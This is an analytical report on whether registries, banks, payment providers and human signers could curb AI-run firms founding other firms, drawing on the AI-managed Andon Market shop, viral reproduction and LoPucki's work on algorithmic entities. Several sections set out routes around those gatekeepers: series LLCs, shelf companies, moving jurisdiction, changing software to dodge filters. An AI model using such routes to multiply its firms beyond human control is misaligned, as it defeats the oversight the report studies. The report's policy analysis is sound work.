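# How new firms depend on registries, banks and human registrants, and whether those gatekeepers could limit the reproduction of AI-run firms

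## What it means for a firm to reproduce

A new firm comes into existence only when a person signs for it and a public office records it. To trade on any scale, it usually also needs a bank to hold its money and a payment company to collect from its customers. Governments and banks designed these steps for human founders and have since added identity checks to many of them, largely to stop criminals from hiding behind companies.

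In 2025 and 2026, a handful of businesses began operating with an AI system as manager. Humans started the best-known examples. If such businesses could one day start others, their numbers might rise without anyone deciding that they should, and the paperwork of founding a company would become one of the few points at which people could slow the rise. Judging how well that would work requires a definition of a firm, drawn from law, and a criterion for when one firm counts as the offspring of another, drawn from biology.

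### Legal entities and limited liability

A legal entity is an organisation, such as a company, that can legally own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. If a baker rents a shop as a private person, the landlord's contract is with the baker, but if the baker signs on behalf of a company, the contract is with the company and stands even if the baker sells the company or dies. The company still needs someone to sign for it.

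Most companies also give their owners limited liability, which means they can lose no more than they invested. If three people invest $20,000 each in a company, and the company borrows $100,000 and fails with nothing left, the owners lose their $60,000 but the lender cannot take their houses. However, lenders and landlords often refuse to deal with a young company unless an owner personally guarantees the debt, and courts sometimes set the protection aside when owners have used a company for fraud. Partners in an ordinary partnership generally lack this protection and owe its debts themselves. In the United States, small businesses often choose the limited liability company, or LLC, which offers the protection with few rules about who manages what.

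A business is an activity, including the shop, stock, customers, prices and staff habits, while an entity is the legal container that holds it. One entity can hold several businesses, and a large business may span dozens of entities. An entity can stay on a public register for years with no business in it. Some businesses have no separate entity, as when a plumber trades under their own name. An owner can also move a business by selling the shop and its stock to another company and keeping the original company, now empty.

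The distinction between a business and its legal entity matters because an AI system can take over running the business without changing the entity. The register would show the same name, address and directors.

### An AI-run firm: Andon Market

In this report, an AI-run firm is a business in which AI agents make the day-to-day decisions, whoever owns it. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, a web browser or a payment card.

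Andon Market, a gift shop on Union Street in San Francisco, is the case reporters have covered most closely. It opened on 10 April 2026, and an AI agent named Luna manages it. The start-up behind the shop, Andon Labs, tests how AI agents behave when they run real businesses, and had earlier put agents in charge of vending machines and radio stations. *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a New York Times story syndicated in The Star, reports that the company's founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account, gave Luna a debit card and told it to make a profit.

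Luna did much of the rest. It chose the stock, prices, opening hours and decor, and found painters and a contractor to fit out the shop, as blooloop's *Andon Market* describes. It advertised for shop staff and interviewed them by phone. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's blog, Luna wrote that it makes dozens of decisions each day, most without human input, including decisions about vendor outreach, pricing, inventory orders and staff schedules. It said that it refers broken tools and strategic doubts to what it calls the Board.

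An agent's account of its own independence is weak evidence, and others saw the shop differently. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from the news site SFGate who thought humans still had to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions, and a clerk who felt he was more or less running the shop himself beside an AI with a checklist. Luna's mistakes are better evidence than either side's description. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the surplus on sale, and it tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for a shopfront in California. A human who approved each decision beforehand would presumably have caught both mistakes.

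Humans keep the final say at Andon Market on decisions with serious legal consequences. In August 2026 Andon Labs dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and headlines credited the firing to the AI. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Luna had written an attendance policy months before and then lost track of it. Staff at Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and to consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal only after that, and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Market is still AI-run in the sense defined above, which concerns the daily business.

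### Who founded the shop

KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* refers to Andon Market's human owners, who gave Luna the money, the lease and the goal. Andon Labs employs all the staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, and calls the project a controlled experiment. The shop's archived home page nevertheless calls it the city's first AI-owned boutique and carries a motto signed "Luna, Owner".

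People had formed the company before Luna, the AI agent, did any work. Luna had job advertisements online within five minutes of being switched on, and Ryan notes in *Will AI Store Managers Be Better Than Human Ones?* that the agent uploaded the articles of incorporation, the document that creates a company when a registry accepts it, to prove to the job sites that the business was genuine.

Accounts differ on whether the two founders or Andon Labs signed the lease. Both versions can be true, since a company signs only through a person, but the difference would matter if the shop failed. Rent of $7,500 a month for three years comes to $270,000, nearly three times the sum in Luna's account. The company owes the rent if the founders signed on its behalf, but the founders owe it if they signed or guaranteed the lease as individuals. Luna can't owe rent in either case because it is not a legal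 person, so a landlord who wanted to be sure of the rent had to rely on somebody else.

Andon Labs opened a second business a few weeks later. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), it signed a lease on a café in Stockholm and gave the café to another agent, Mona. Luna had no part in that. A company that humans run had started both AI-run businesses.

### The conditions for natural selection

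Natural selection helps explain why it matters who founds new firms. It operates on any population, living or not, that meets three conditions. Members must vary. Offspring must inherit some of that variation, so that they resemble their parents more than they resemble the population at large. And some members must leave more offspring than others, partly because of the traits they pass on. Traits that help their bearers reproduce then become more common over the generations, whether or not anybody wants them to.

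Ordinary firms meet the conditions only loosely. They vary widely, and some have many subsidiaries and spin-offs while most have none. Inheritance is the condition they meet least well. A spin-off may take a few of the parent's people and habits with it, but new managers soon make changes, and much of what made the parent successful was never written down.

An AI-run firm could pass on far more, because its instructions, software and records are files that can be copied easily and exactly. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced a product along these lines, a platform called Pion. Slashdot reports that people can use it to hand a business over to persistent agents equipped with email, phone, banking and a browser. Pion is a research preview with a waiting list, and humans decide which businesses go onto it. Still, it shows that the manager of one firm can become the manager of another without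 years of training.

Copying is also limited because a firm cannot reliably pass on an AI model that an outside supplier can replace overnight. When Luna opened, it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, from December 2026, shows the name of a later model, Claude Fable 5.2, on the shop's checkout screen. The shop changed models without changing its lease, staff or stock. If most AI-run firms use models from the same few suppliers, they may differ from one another less than human-run firms do, which would leave less variation for selection to act on.

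Selection also depends on how many offspring a firm leaves, and profit matters only as a means of producing them. A shop that loses money but persuades investors to fund three copies of itself reproduces more successfully than a profitable shop that pays everything to its owners and leaves no copies. Andon Market has neither made a profit nor reproduced. By September its $100,000 had fallen to about $60,000, and its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI itself.

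*An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey chapter by Hadfield and Koh (2025), describes an extreme case of fast copying, modelled by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes. Machines in the model can produce either goods for people or more machines, and a few "mutant" machines tend to multiply faster than one for one. Prices would steer resources away from the mutants if buyers could always recognise them, but buyers in the model cannot, and the mutants take over in every stable equilibrium. All economic activity then consists of AI making AI, and human consumption falls to zero.

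The model is theoretical, and its machines, unlike firms, need no lease, bank or signature. Its pessimistic conclusion rests on one assumption, that nobody can reliably tell the fast copiers from the rest. Checks on new firms are meant to distinguish one kind of entrant from another, so the model gives a reason to care what those checks look for and how well they work.

### When one firm founds another

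Founding here means creating a new legal entity that begins to do business. One firm founds another when it supplies the money, code, instructions or staff that the new firm uses to start trading. A shop like Andon Market would have founded another firm if its agent had set aside part of the takings, arranged for a new company to be formed, copied its own instructions to a second agent and paid the first month's rent on a second shop.

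A firm that opens another branch inside the same legal entity has grown rather than reproduced, because no second firm exists. A person who starts a company on their own initiative, as Petersson and Backlund did, adds a firm to the population without any existing firm having reproduced.

The Stockholm café could count as growth or reproduction, depending on how Andon Labs set it up. If the company runs the café through an entity that already existed, the company has grown. If it formed a new entity and supplied the money and the agent, one firm founded another. In either case, the café is not the offspring of an AI-run firm, because humans managed Andon Labs.

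AI-run firms can also appear without a new firm being founded. *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) reports that Skyfall AI, whose founders are human, intends to spend up to $1 million on a small software or e-commerce business and let its AI run much of it. Such a business would already have a registration, paying customers and presumably a bank account. The number of AI-run firms could grow a good deal through such conversions, and a registry that looked only at new companies would miss them.

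A founding is the parent firm's work if the initiative and the means come from the parent. Who fills in the form cannot be the test, because in practice it will almost always be a human. Viruses similarly depend on a cell's machinery to reproduce, which biologists call scaffolded reproduction, but the offspring are still considered the virus's.

### The gatekeepers

A gatekeeper is a body or person whose consent a new firm needs. A typical firm meets four, in this order:

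1. The registrant, the human being who signs for the new firm or is named as answerable for it.
2. The registry, the public office that records legal entities and brings them into existence, such as Companies House in the United Kingdom or the Division of Corporations in Delaware.
3. The bank, which opens an account in the firm's name and can later close it.
4. The payment provider, which lets the firm take cards and online payments.

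At Andon Market, humans had completed the early steps of setting up the firm before Luna, the AI agent, began. Luna has access to the bank account, but the founders put the money there. A firm that cannot collect money is no longer a business, even if it is still registered. The Next Web reports that two doctors from a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs from the shop in June 2026 but found Luna offline and a clerk whom nobody had authorised to take money. They then spent about two weeks on emails and payment links that failed.

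Each gatekeeper could refuse to help a new firm, and two sets of rules already give some of them reasons to. Know-your-customer rules require banks and similar businesses to identify and check their customers and monitor their accounts. Beneficial-ownership rules try to trace each legal entity to the human who ultimately owns or controls it. Lawmakers wrote both with money launderers and tax evaders in mind. But other laws could make it easier for AI to run companies. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a draft bill, not yet introduced as of November 2026, that would let AI agents be the legal managers of a new type of company.

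To control reproduction, these four gatekeepers would have to use the rules they have, or could plausibly get, to keep AI-run firms from founding new ones faster than old ones close, while still letting ordinary founders through. They could do this without stopping every such founding, as long as each AI-run firm founded, on average, fewer than one other in its lifetime and humans were not adding more.

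The main difficulty, as Andon Market suggests, is that existing checks cover who owns a firm and who answers for it, and Luna does neither. A bank that checked Andon Market carefully would have found a real company, two founders who gave their names to the newspapers and a lawful trade in candles and books, so it would have had no reason to refuse.

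## Scaffolded reproduction in viruses and in firms

A firm may be able to reproduce through registries and banks much as a virus does through a cell. Philosophers of biology disagree about what counts as reproduction, and the answer affects which new firms count as offspring and what a gatekeeper would have to look for.

### Simple, collective and scaffolded reproducers

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2009) begins with the everyday idea that reproduction happens when existing individuals produce a new individual of broadly the same kind. Growth doesn't count because it produces no new individual, and neither does the arrival of something with no definite parents.

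He then divides reproducers by where the copying machinery is. A bacterium is a simple reproducer because the equipment that copies its DNA and splits the cell in two is inside it, though it needs food from its surroundings. A human being is a collective reproducer because it is made of cells that can also reproduce. Genes and viruses are scaffolded reproducers, which depend on machinery outside themselves.

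Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, groups viruses with genes because a virus reproduces only by entering a cell and inducing it to copy the viral genes and make coats for new particles. A bacterium would divide in a dish of nutrients, but a virus can't reproduce there without cells. Viruses still vary, pass on their variations and leave different numbers of copies, so natural selection acts on them. Godfrey-Smith calls anything that undergoes selection this way a Darwinian individual. Chromosomes qualify, though they are not organisms, and by the same standard a firm would not have to be alive or self-sufficient to evolve.

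The boundaries between the categories are loose, and firms are hard to classify. A large company's own lawyers and accountants may do most of the work of setting up a subsidiary, but no company can itself grant a subsidiary legal status.

Reproduction and growth can be hard to tell apart. What look like hundreds of quaking aspen trees can be trunks growing from one root system, and strawberry plants send out runners that take root and may break off. Godfrey-Smith takes a permissive view of what counts as reproduction in such cases. If the shoots vary, pass on their differences and produce different numbers of further shoots, selection can act on them. Selection could also act on the branches of a chain of shops that copied its best branch's instructions to fifty new branches inside one company. Legally the chain would only have grown, so the registry would have no new company to record.

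Registrations can also overcount reproduction. Many of a caterpillar's cells may die when it becomes a butterfly, but Godfrey-Smith does not count this as the kind of reproduction that matters for evolution, because one caterpillar can become only one butterfly. Similarly, when an owner moves a business into a newly formed company and closes the old one, the registry records a new company, but there is still only one business.

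### Whether a parent must hand over part of itself

James Griesemer, a philosopher at the University of California, Davis, defines reproduction more strictly, in a phrase Godfrey-Smith quotes, as "multiplication with material overlap of propagules with developmental capacity". A propagule is what the offspring grows from, such as a seed or an egg. Material overlap means that parts of the parent become parts of the offspring, as when a bacterium divides and each half keeps some of the original cell. Developmental capacity means that the offspring changes during its life until it can reproduce.

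Godfrey-Smith's main counterexample to definitions of reproduction that require material overlap between parent and offspring is the retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. A retrovirus carries its genes as RNA, which is copied into DNA inside a host cell. The cell later uses that DNA to make fresh RNA and protein for new particles, so no part of a new particle comes from the old one unless the cell happens to recycle some material. Yet HIV clearly evolves, so Godfrey-Smith concludes that such definitions are too narrow for a theory of evolution. He calls these cases formal reproduction, because the parent determines the offspring's form without contributing its matter.

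Prions, the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease and some other diseases, are harder to classify. A prion causes existing proteins of the same type to take on its shape. Godfrey-Smith considers prions a very dubious case of reproduction, which is hard to separate from transformation here.

Griesemer (2013), in *Scaffolded Development*, responded by arguing that HIV is a reproducer under his own account of reproduction. He says development usually relies on scaffolding, meaning interactions that give a developing thing capacities it would otherwise gain more slowly, with more difficulty or not at all. He argues that these interactions materially link an HIV particle to its offspring in ways far more complex than a division into formal and material reproduction allows.

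Newer technology has added cases in which the parent contributes only a pattern. Biologists have built yeast chromosomes from nucleotides, the units of DNA, which manufacturers often supply. *Are synthetic genomes parts of a genetic lineage?* (Babcock 2019) argues that these chromosomes still belong to the yeast's lineage and that making them is scaffolded reproduction. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues 2011), a set of reviews with the same title as the book, Daniel Dennett imagined a more extreme case. A computer reads and combines a couple's genomes, and a laboratory builds the resulting DNA and puts it into an egg. Godfrey-Smith accepted that the child would be the couple's offspring and named retroviruses as the nearest real case.

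Firms can be material or formal parents. A shop that gives a new shop cash and two of its staff overlaps with it materially. A shop whose agent copies its instructions to another agent, which then raises money from strangers to start a new shop, is only a formal parent. Both new shops are offspring under Godfrey-Smith's account, but a strict requirement of material overlap would exclude the second. Godfrey-Smith's account seems right for the purposes of selection, because the copied instructions carry the traits. Formal parentage also leaves less evidence for gatekeepers, because a bank can see a transfer between companies, but neither a bank nor a registry sees someone copy a file.

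Prions also have a counterpart among firms. Conversions like the one Skyfall AI plans change how an existing firm behaves without creating a new one.

### How HIV makes more HIV

Nee (2016), in *The evolutionary ecology of molecular replicators*, describes a virus as a template, the genes, together with the machinery those genes encode. The cell supplies the raw materials for both. In HIV's case the work divides as follows:

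1. To enter, the virus brings a surface protein that fits two proteins on the outside of certain immune cells. The cell supplies those two proteins and the membrane with which the virus fuses.
2. To turn its genes into DNA, the virus brings the RNA and an enzyme called reverse transcriptase. The cell supplies the nucleotides.
3. To insert the DNA into a chromosome, the virus brings another enzyme, integrase. The cell supplies the chromosome and from then on copies the viral genes whenever it copies its own.
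4. To make the parts of new particles, the virus contributes only instructions. The cell's enzymes read the viral DNA into RNA, and its ribosomes, the structures that build proteins, do the rest with the cell's amino acids and energy.
5. To leave, viral proteins gather at the cell's edge with fresh copies of the RNA. The cell supplies the membrane that wraps each particle and the proteins that pinch it off.
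6. To become infectious, the new particle uses a viral enzyme, protease, to cut its proteins to their final shape. The cell has no further part in this.

The last step looks something like development in Griesemer's sense, although Godfrey-Smith thinks that applying the word to viruses pushes the concept hard.

Viruses differ in how much machinery they encode. Satellite tobacco mosaic virus encodes its own coat protein but relies on a second virus for other machinery, and some smaller replicators encode nothing. Nee models a trade-off between making machinery and making more templates. Each copy of a template becomes machinery with probability *x* or stays a template with probability 1 − *x*. A template can also use machinery made by the *P* other replicators around it, whose average strategy is *y*, so its fitness is proportional to (1 − *x*)(*x* + *Py*). When the others' strategies are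 statistically independent of its own, the stable value of *x* is 1/(2 + *P*). In the model, half of a template's copies therefore become machinery when it is alone, a tenth when it is among 8 others, and a hundredth when it is among 98 others.

In the model, the machinery comes from other replicators, so the closest parallel for firms is the services they buy from one another, such as bookkeeping, contract drafting and company formation. If those services are cheap and open to everyone, a line of firms gains little by maintaining its own. The firms best at multiplying might then depend most on outsiders, and a widely used service could halt many lines at once if it stopped dealing with them.

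### How one shop would found another

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey notes in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) that businesses vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. He thinks AI could change this if a business's routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of deciding were held in portable AI systems. People or the systems themselves could then copy them into new settings, recruit new staff and produce organisations that resemble their parents. Rainey presents this as speculation in an opinion article.

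The table divides up the work for an imaginary AI-run shop that founds a second one.

| Step | What the parent shop brings | What outsiders supply |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Part of its takings | A bank to hold and transfer the money, and perhaps investors |
| Copying the manager | Software, prompts, and records of what sold and which suppliers were reliable | An AI company to run the model and a host for the software |
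| Forming the company | A name, draft articles of incorporation and the fee | A registrant who signs and a registry that accepts the filing |
| Opening accounts | The new company's papers, a description of the business and a first deposit | A bank and a payment provider |
| Fitting out | Template contracts, a stock list and a shop design | A landlord, builders, suppliers and staff |
| Trading | Nothing more, if the new shop can support itself | Customers |

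Registering a company is also something like HIV's third step, in which the viral DNA enters a chromosome and the cell then treats it like any other gene. Once a company is on the register, courts and banks treat it like any other company.

Of the items in the middle column, the parent can copy software, prompts and templates exactly for its offspring at almost no cost, but it can only divide its money. By September 2026 Andon Market had spent too much of its opening money to give a second shop the same amount.

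A new company does not inherit its parent's legal status or bank accounts. It needs its own registration, and a bank that approved the parent can still refuse the offspring. A landlord who leased to the parent must also decide whether to lease to the new company. Gatekeepers have power over reproduction because each new firm needs its own approval from them.

### Where the comparison breaks down

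A cell builds the virus, but a registry only adds a company to a list. The landlord, the builders and the AI supplier set up the shop, and they will deal with almost anyone who pays. If a registry refused to register the second shop, the parent would still have the copied instructions, the stock and the money, and could open the shop as a branch. It would then owe the branch's debts, so one bad lease could bankrupt both shops. The refusal would therefore make expansion riskier, and the parent would grow instead of reproducing, but it might still expand.

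Gatekeepers also gain from accepting new firms, whereas a cell gets nothing from HIV, which usually kills it. Registries charge fees, banks earn money from accounts and payment providers take a share of each sale. A founder whom one bank turns away can try a competitor. But a bank, unlike a cell, can ask what the money is for, compare the answer with what other applicants said, refuse, or approve the account and close it a month later.

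The biggest difference between viruses and firms is that a firm can start without a parent. Every HIV particle descends from an earlier one, so a drug that blocked every new infection would stop the virus from spreading. People start most firms without a parent firm, and human-run companies start others, as Andon Labs did with Andon Market. Even if gatekeepers stopped every AI-run firm from founding another, people and their companies could keep founding AI-run firms, and the total might still rise.

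### Giving each agent its own company

Scaffolding can supply more than copying machinery. Black, Bourrat and Rainey (2019) show in *Ecological scaffolding and the evolution of individuality* that an environment can give groups the properties that natural selection requires, even when the groups have none of these properties themselves.

Their model has patches of food, each colonised by a single cell. The cell's descendants multiply until the food runs out, then start to die. At a fixed interval, something external, such as wind or a tide, carries cells to fresh patches, each of which again receives one founder. A patch with more living cells at that moment tends to send out more founders. The patches therefore vary and leave different numbers of offspring, and new patches resemble old ones because a single founder passes on its type.

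Which cells win depends on the time between dispersals. In one run, cells with a starting growth rate of 1.8 reached their greatest number after 16.5 units of time. When dispersal came every 10 units, faster growth evolved until it reached the model's ceiling of 2. When it came every 30 units, slower growth evolved, even though fast cells beat slow ones within any patch they share, because the fast cells had used up their food early and had few survivors left to disperse.

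If the patches or the dispersal disappeared, the groups would lose these properties immediately, so Black and colleagues call the properties "Darwinian-like". In *Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality by Endogenization of Scaffolded Properties*, Bourrat (2022) distinguishes them from pseudo-Darwinian properties, which exist only because an observer chose to group some things together, and fully Darwinian properties, which come from mechanisms inside the group that also help it withstand outside changes. Mechanisms inside a group can later take over a process that outside structure started. In Bourrat's simulation, a trade-off between growing and dispersing let groups keep their evolved traits after the scaffold had gone. Black and colleagues also describe an experiment in which lineages of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* had to alternate between forming a mat and dispersing. After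 ten generations, the most successful lineage had evolved a genetic switch that made this alternation reliable.

An owner of AI agents could build a scaffold of this kind, with companies as the patches. If fifty agents work in one company with one bank account, one agent's losses come out of another's earnings, and it may be hard to tell which agents are any good. If each agent has its own company, each has its own balance and debts, and can go bankrupt without the rest.

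That gives the owner separate units that can vary and fail. Reproduction and heredity require a further rule, and the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Ecological scaffolding* describes a laboratory version of such a rule. Bacteria grow in droplets separated by oil, and mutations change the droplets' colour. Droplets that are not bright enough are eliminated, and the brightest are split in two. An owner who closed the weakest companies and started new ones from copies of the strongest agents' files would be applying the same rule to firms. If every new company started from one standard template instead, it would not inherit anything that successful companies had learned.

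Companies may also be separate only on paper. If the owner moves cash between them at will and sends all fifty agents the same new instructions every night, the arrangement is close to Bourrat's pseudo-Darwinian case. Prieto argues in *Individuality and selection redux* that something can be a unit of selection without being an individual. If so, agents or their prompts could compete and multiply inside a single company. Giving each agent its own company would probably make selection sharper, but forbidding it would not rule selection out.

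The result about intervals may carry over to firms, though this is conjecture. An owner who each month copied the companies with the most customers would favour fast growers, including some that would run out of money within the year. If a company had to trade for two years before founding another, companies that still had money by then would have the advantage. A waiting period might therefore change which firms multiply as well as how quickly.

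An AI-run firm could eventually take over the decision about when to found another, which Bourrat would call endogenization. Legal status would still have to come from outside the firm as long as only registries can grant it. Rainey warns that if selection came to act on businesses and their AI systems together, people in those businesses would keep their places to the extent that they complied with AI-mediated routines. He compares their possible position to that of mitochondria, which were once free-living bacteria and are now essential but subordinate parts of our cells.

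### Drugs that act on the host

Antiviral drugs can target the virus or something in the patient's cells that the virus needs. Most target the virus, which often evolves resistance. Oseltamivir, for example, blocks an enzyme that influenza viruses carry. According to *Host cell entry receptors as pharmacological targets in respiratory viral infections*, a single change in that enzyme produced widespread resistance in H1N1 influenza without making the virus any less fit. Resistant forms of the virus that causes COVID-19 also emerged when researchers grew it in the presence of nirmatrelvir, a newer drug.

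Host-targeted drugs are harder for viruses to escape because the virus's genes do not control the drug's target. *Preparing for the next viral threat with broad-spectrum antivirals* cites experiments in cell cultures and in mice with dengue that support this. In patients, resistance to cyclophilin inhibitors, which block a human protein that hepatitis C exploits, appeared later and at lower levels than resistance to drugs aimed at the virus. Many viruses use the same host proteins, so one drug may work against several of them.

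The disadvantage is that the patient needs those proteins too. *Broad-acting antivirals* calls this toxicity the main challenge for such drugs. *Targeting Human Proteins for Antiviral Drug Discovery and Repurposing Efforts* notes that in phase II trials, the cyclophilin inhibitor alisporivir raised patients' levels of blood fats and bilirubin, a waste product that the liver clears. It also warns that viruses may respond by switching to other hosts. Host-targeted drugs have also had fewer successes in late-stage trials.

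Rules about AI-run firms can similarly target either the firms themselves or the registries and banks they depend on. If a rule bans certain agent behaviour or a filter tries to recognise applications written by AI, the firm or its software supplier can quickly change how the software behaves or writes. The firm cannot rewrite the requirements of a registry or bank, but it can still look for another host by registering in a different state or country. Its owners can also lobby for easier rules, which a virus cannot do. The draft Delaware bill on AI-managed companies shows that lawmakers may be willing to loosen them.

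Limits at registries and banks would also burden human founders, who use the same ones. A signature that must be given in person, or a six-week wait for an account, would delay a baker as much as an AI agent. Antiviral drug developers try to avoid similar harm to healthy cells by looking for host factors that the virus needs but the cells can do without, as *Target-Based Antiviral Drug Development Against Human Respiratory Viruses* explains. For firms, a limit on how many companies one person may sign for in a year might come close to this. It would not hinder a baker opening a second shop, but it would affect property investors, who often put each building in its own company.

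## Company registries: how a legal entity is made

Delaware has about 2 million active business entities, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Compliance update* (2026), or almost two for every resident. Its registry collects very little information about the people behind a company, much less than the British registry, Companies House. Officials at both must accept an application that meets the legal requirements, and neither office asks whether an AI agent will make the day-to-day decisions.

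### Forming a Delaware LLC

Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, a founder goes through five steps:

1. The founder chooses a name and appoints a registered agent, a person or business that accepts official and court papers for the company at a Delaware address.
2. The founder, or someone the founder hires, fills in a certificate of formation. It must give the company's name, the address of its registered office, and the agent's name and address. It need not name an owner or a manager, or describe the business.
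3. An "authorized person" signs the certificate. The signature counts as a statement, under penalty of perjury, that the facts are true to the best of the signer's knowledge.
4. The signer sends the certificate to the Division of Corporations with the filing fee.
5. The office marks it "Filed" with the date and time, and the LLC exists from then on unless the certificate specifies a later date.

The owners also make an operating agreement, a contract about who owns the company and who runs it. They can make it before or after the filing, and the state does not require a copy.

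Staff check that the certificate has the required contents and that the name meets the state's rules. If they find a mistake, they can hold the certificate, and a filer who sends a corrected one within five business days keeps the original filing time. Staff do not need to see anyone's passport. A person who signs for someone else need not show the office any proof of authority, and that authority may rest only on a spoken agreement. Harvard Business Services' *What is a Delaware LLC Certificate of Formation?*, a page by a company that forms LLCs for customers, offers to have the company sign as the authorized person, so the signature may come from somebody who has never met the owner.

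Delaware charges $110 to form an LLC, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Division of Corporations Fee Schedule* (2026). Estimates of the ordinary wait range from one to three business days in File.Business' *How to form an LLC in Delaware for $0 service fee* (2026) to about ten days in BizReport's *How To Start An LLC In Delaware* (2026). The state will respond within 24 hours for an extra $50, or within an hour for an extra $1,000. Each LLC also owes an annual tax, which has risen from $300 to $400, according to Maples Group's *Delaware House Bill 400 Introduces New Fee Changes*. One month's rent at Andon Market, $7,500, would pay the filing fees for 68 LLCs, or the fees and first year's tax for 14.

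### Forming a UK private company

A British founder files more information, most of it about people:

1. The founder chooses a name and a registered office where post will reach the company.
2. One or more initial shareholders, whom the law calls subscribers, sign a memorandum stating that they want to form the company and will each take at least one share.
3. The application names the directors, at least one of whom must be a human being, and the people with significant control, such as anyone who holds more than a quarter of the shares. It also describes the share capital and confirms that the company's purposes are lawful.
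4. The founder files the articles of association, which are the company's internal rules, or accepts the standard set that the law supplies.
5. The registrar issues a certificate of incorporation, and the company exists from the date on it.

Companies House charges £100 for an online application, £124 for a paper one and £156 for same-day service. Online applications usually take about a day.

Until recently the office accepted nearly every complete filing, and its register included directors with obviously invented names. Since March 2024 it has been able to question information that looks wrong, demand evidence and reject applications that contradict its records. Since November 2025 new directors have also had to verify their identity. These checks cover whether the people exist and whether the records agree, but not whether the business plan makes sense or whether the director intends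 to follow an AI agent's recommendations.

### Why registries must accept most applications

Registry officials have little discretion. In Delaware, the Secretary of State must file a certificate that conforms to law after receiving the fee. The UK's Companies Act 2006 obliges the registrar to register a company when the application meets the Act's requirements.

Companies once needed individual permission to form. In Britain the Crown or Parliament granted each charter, and American state legislatures passed a separate act for each corporation. Lawmakers could attach conditions, such as a fixed lifespan or a single permitted line of business, and could refuse for any reason. This gave them control over how many companies existed and what they did. The system also favoured applicants with money and political connections. Requests increased as factories and railways needed capital from many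 investors.

General incorporation laws let anyone form a company by following a standard procedure instead of seeking permission. New York passed an early one in 1811 for manufacturers, limiting each company to $100,000 of capital and a life of 20 years. Britain introduced registration in 1844 and general limited liability in 1855. Later laws dropped most of the limits on size, lifespan and purpose.

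The number of people needed to form a company has also fallen, from seven under the British act of 1856 to one for a private company today. Bayern (2019) notes in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* that American lawyers once regarded even the one-person company as a controversial loophole.

Registrars can still refuse to register a company with an unlawful purpose. In 1931 the English Court of Appeal upheld a refusal to register a company that would have sold Irish lottery tickets, because selling them was illegal in England. Selling candles and books with an AI agent as manager is legal, so a registrar would have no ground for refusing a new company spawned by Andon Market. A legislature would have to create such a ground, for example by requiring a company to name a responsible human for each shop or by limiting how many companies one person may form.

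### Getting an entity without the usual founding

An existing firm has several other ways to get a new legal entity, or something close to one.

The simplest way for one firm to create another is to form a subsidiary, a company that it owns. The parent goes through the same registry steps as a human owner would. The registry's records may not show the relationship, since a Delaware certificate need not name the owner.

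Delaware also lets an LLC divide into two or more companies. The LLC files a certificate of division and allocates its property and debts among the resulting companies, and it may survive or cease to exist. The state charges $220 for the division, plus the usual $110 to form each new LLC. This would count as reproduction even under a definition that requires material overlap between parent and offspring.

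A series LLC can contain parts, called series, that each have their own assets, debts and business, and some of these need no registration of their own. If the company keeps separate records and follows the other rules, creditors of one series generally cannot claim the assets of another, although courts outside Delaware have limited experience with the arrangement. A registered series needs its own $110 certificate and owes a $100 annual tax. A protected series needs only a provision in the private operating agreement, as long as the LLC's public certificate gives notice that its series have separate liabilities.

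An owner could therefore give each of fifty agents its own balance and its own risk of failure by using a separate series for each within one LLC. The registry would record only one company, as it does when a chain copies its best branch, so a limit on new registrations would not apply to the series.

A firm can also buy a company that already exists. Some formation companies register "shelf companies" in advance and keep them unused until a customer wants one. The buyer gets an older registration date and doesn't have to wait. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) reports that American law did not require sellers to check the buyer's identity or keep a record of the sale. Someone still has to register each shelf company, so a limit on registrations would eventually reduce the supply. It would have less effect on purchases of working businesses, such as the purchase Skyfall AI plans, because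 millions of those businesses already exist.

### LoPucki's argument

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor then at the University of California, Los Angeles, concluded that governments probably could not stop algorithms from controlling companies. LoPucki argued that algorithms can lawfully control most kinds of entity, that entities can move easily between legal systems, that governments do not know who controls the entities they register, and that competition for registrations prevents governments from fixing any of this.

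LoPucki writes about a narrower category than AI-run firms. An "algorithmic entity" is one whose algorithm makes the decisions without human participation and which humans can no longer modify. Andon Market is not one, because its human owners can overrule or replace Luna. But only the first part of LoPucki's argument depends on this definition. The other three parts are relevant to any firm that tries to avoid a registry's rules.

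One of LoPucki's main worries is that an algorithmic entity operating online could reproduce by forming another entity and copying its software. A human owner who wants a second independent company, by contrast, has to find and motivate a second person. If copies of an algorithmic entity existed in three countries, a court that closed one would leave the other two in business.

#### Lawful control by an algorithm

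LoPucki tested Delaware law by forming a company, BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate said that it would have no board of directors and that an LLC would manage it. Delaware accepted the certificate and, later, an annual report that named no director. LoPucki concluded that Delaware does not require a human to take part in managing a corporation. If one company can manage another, two companies could manage each other, with an algorithm making the decisions for both. The argument builds on Shawn Bayern's proposal for an LLC with no members, which other lawyers dispute.

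The test is weaker than it looks because an office that checks little more than form will accept many documents that a court might later reject. LoPucki cites no ruling that upholds a company without any humans. Bayern replies that somebody would first have to discover the arrangement and then prove it in court, which is difficult when the operating agreement is private.

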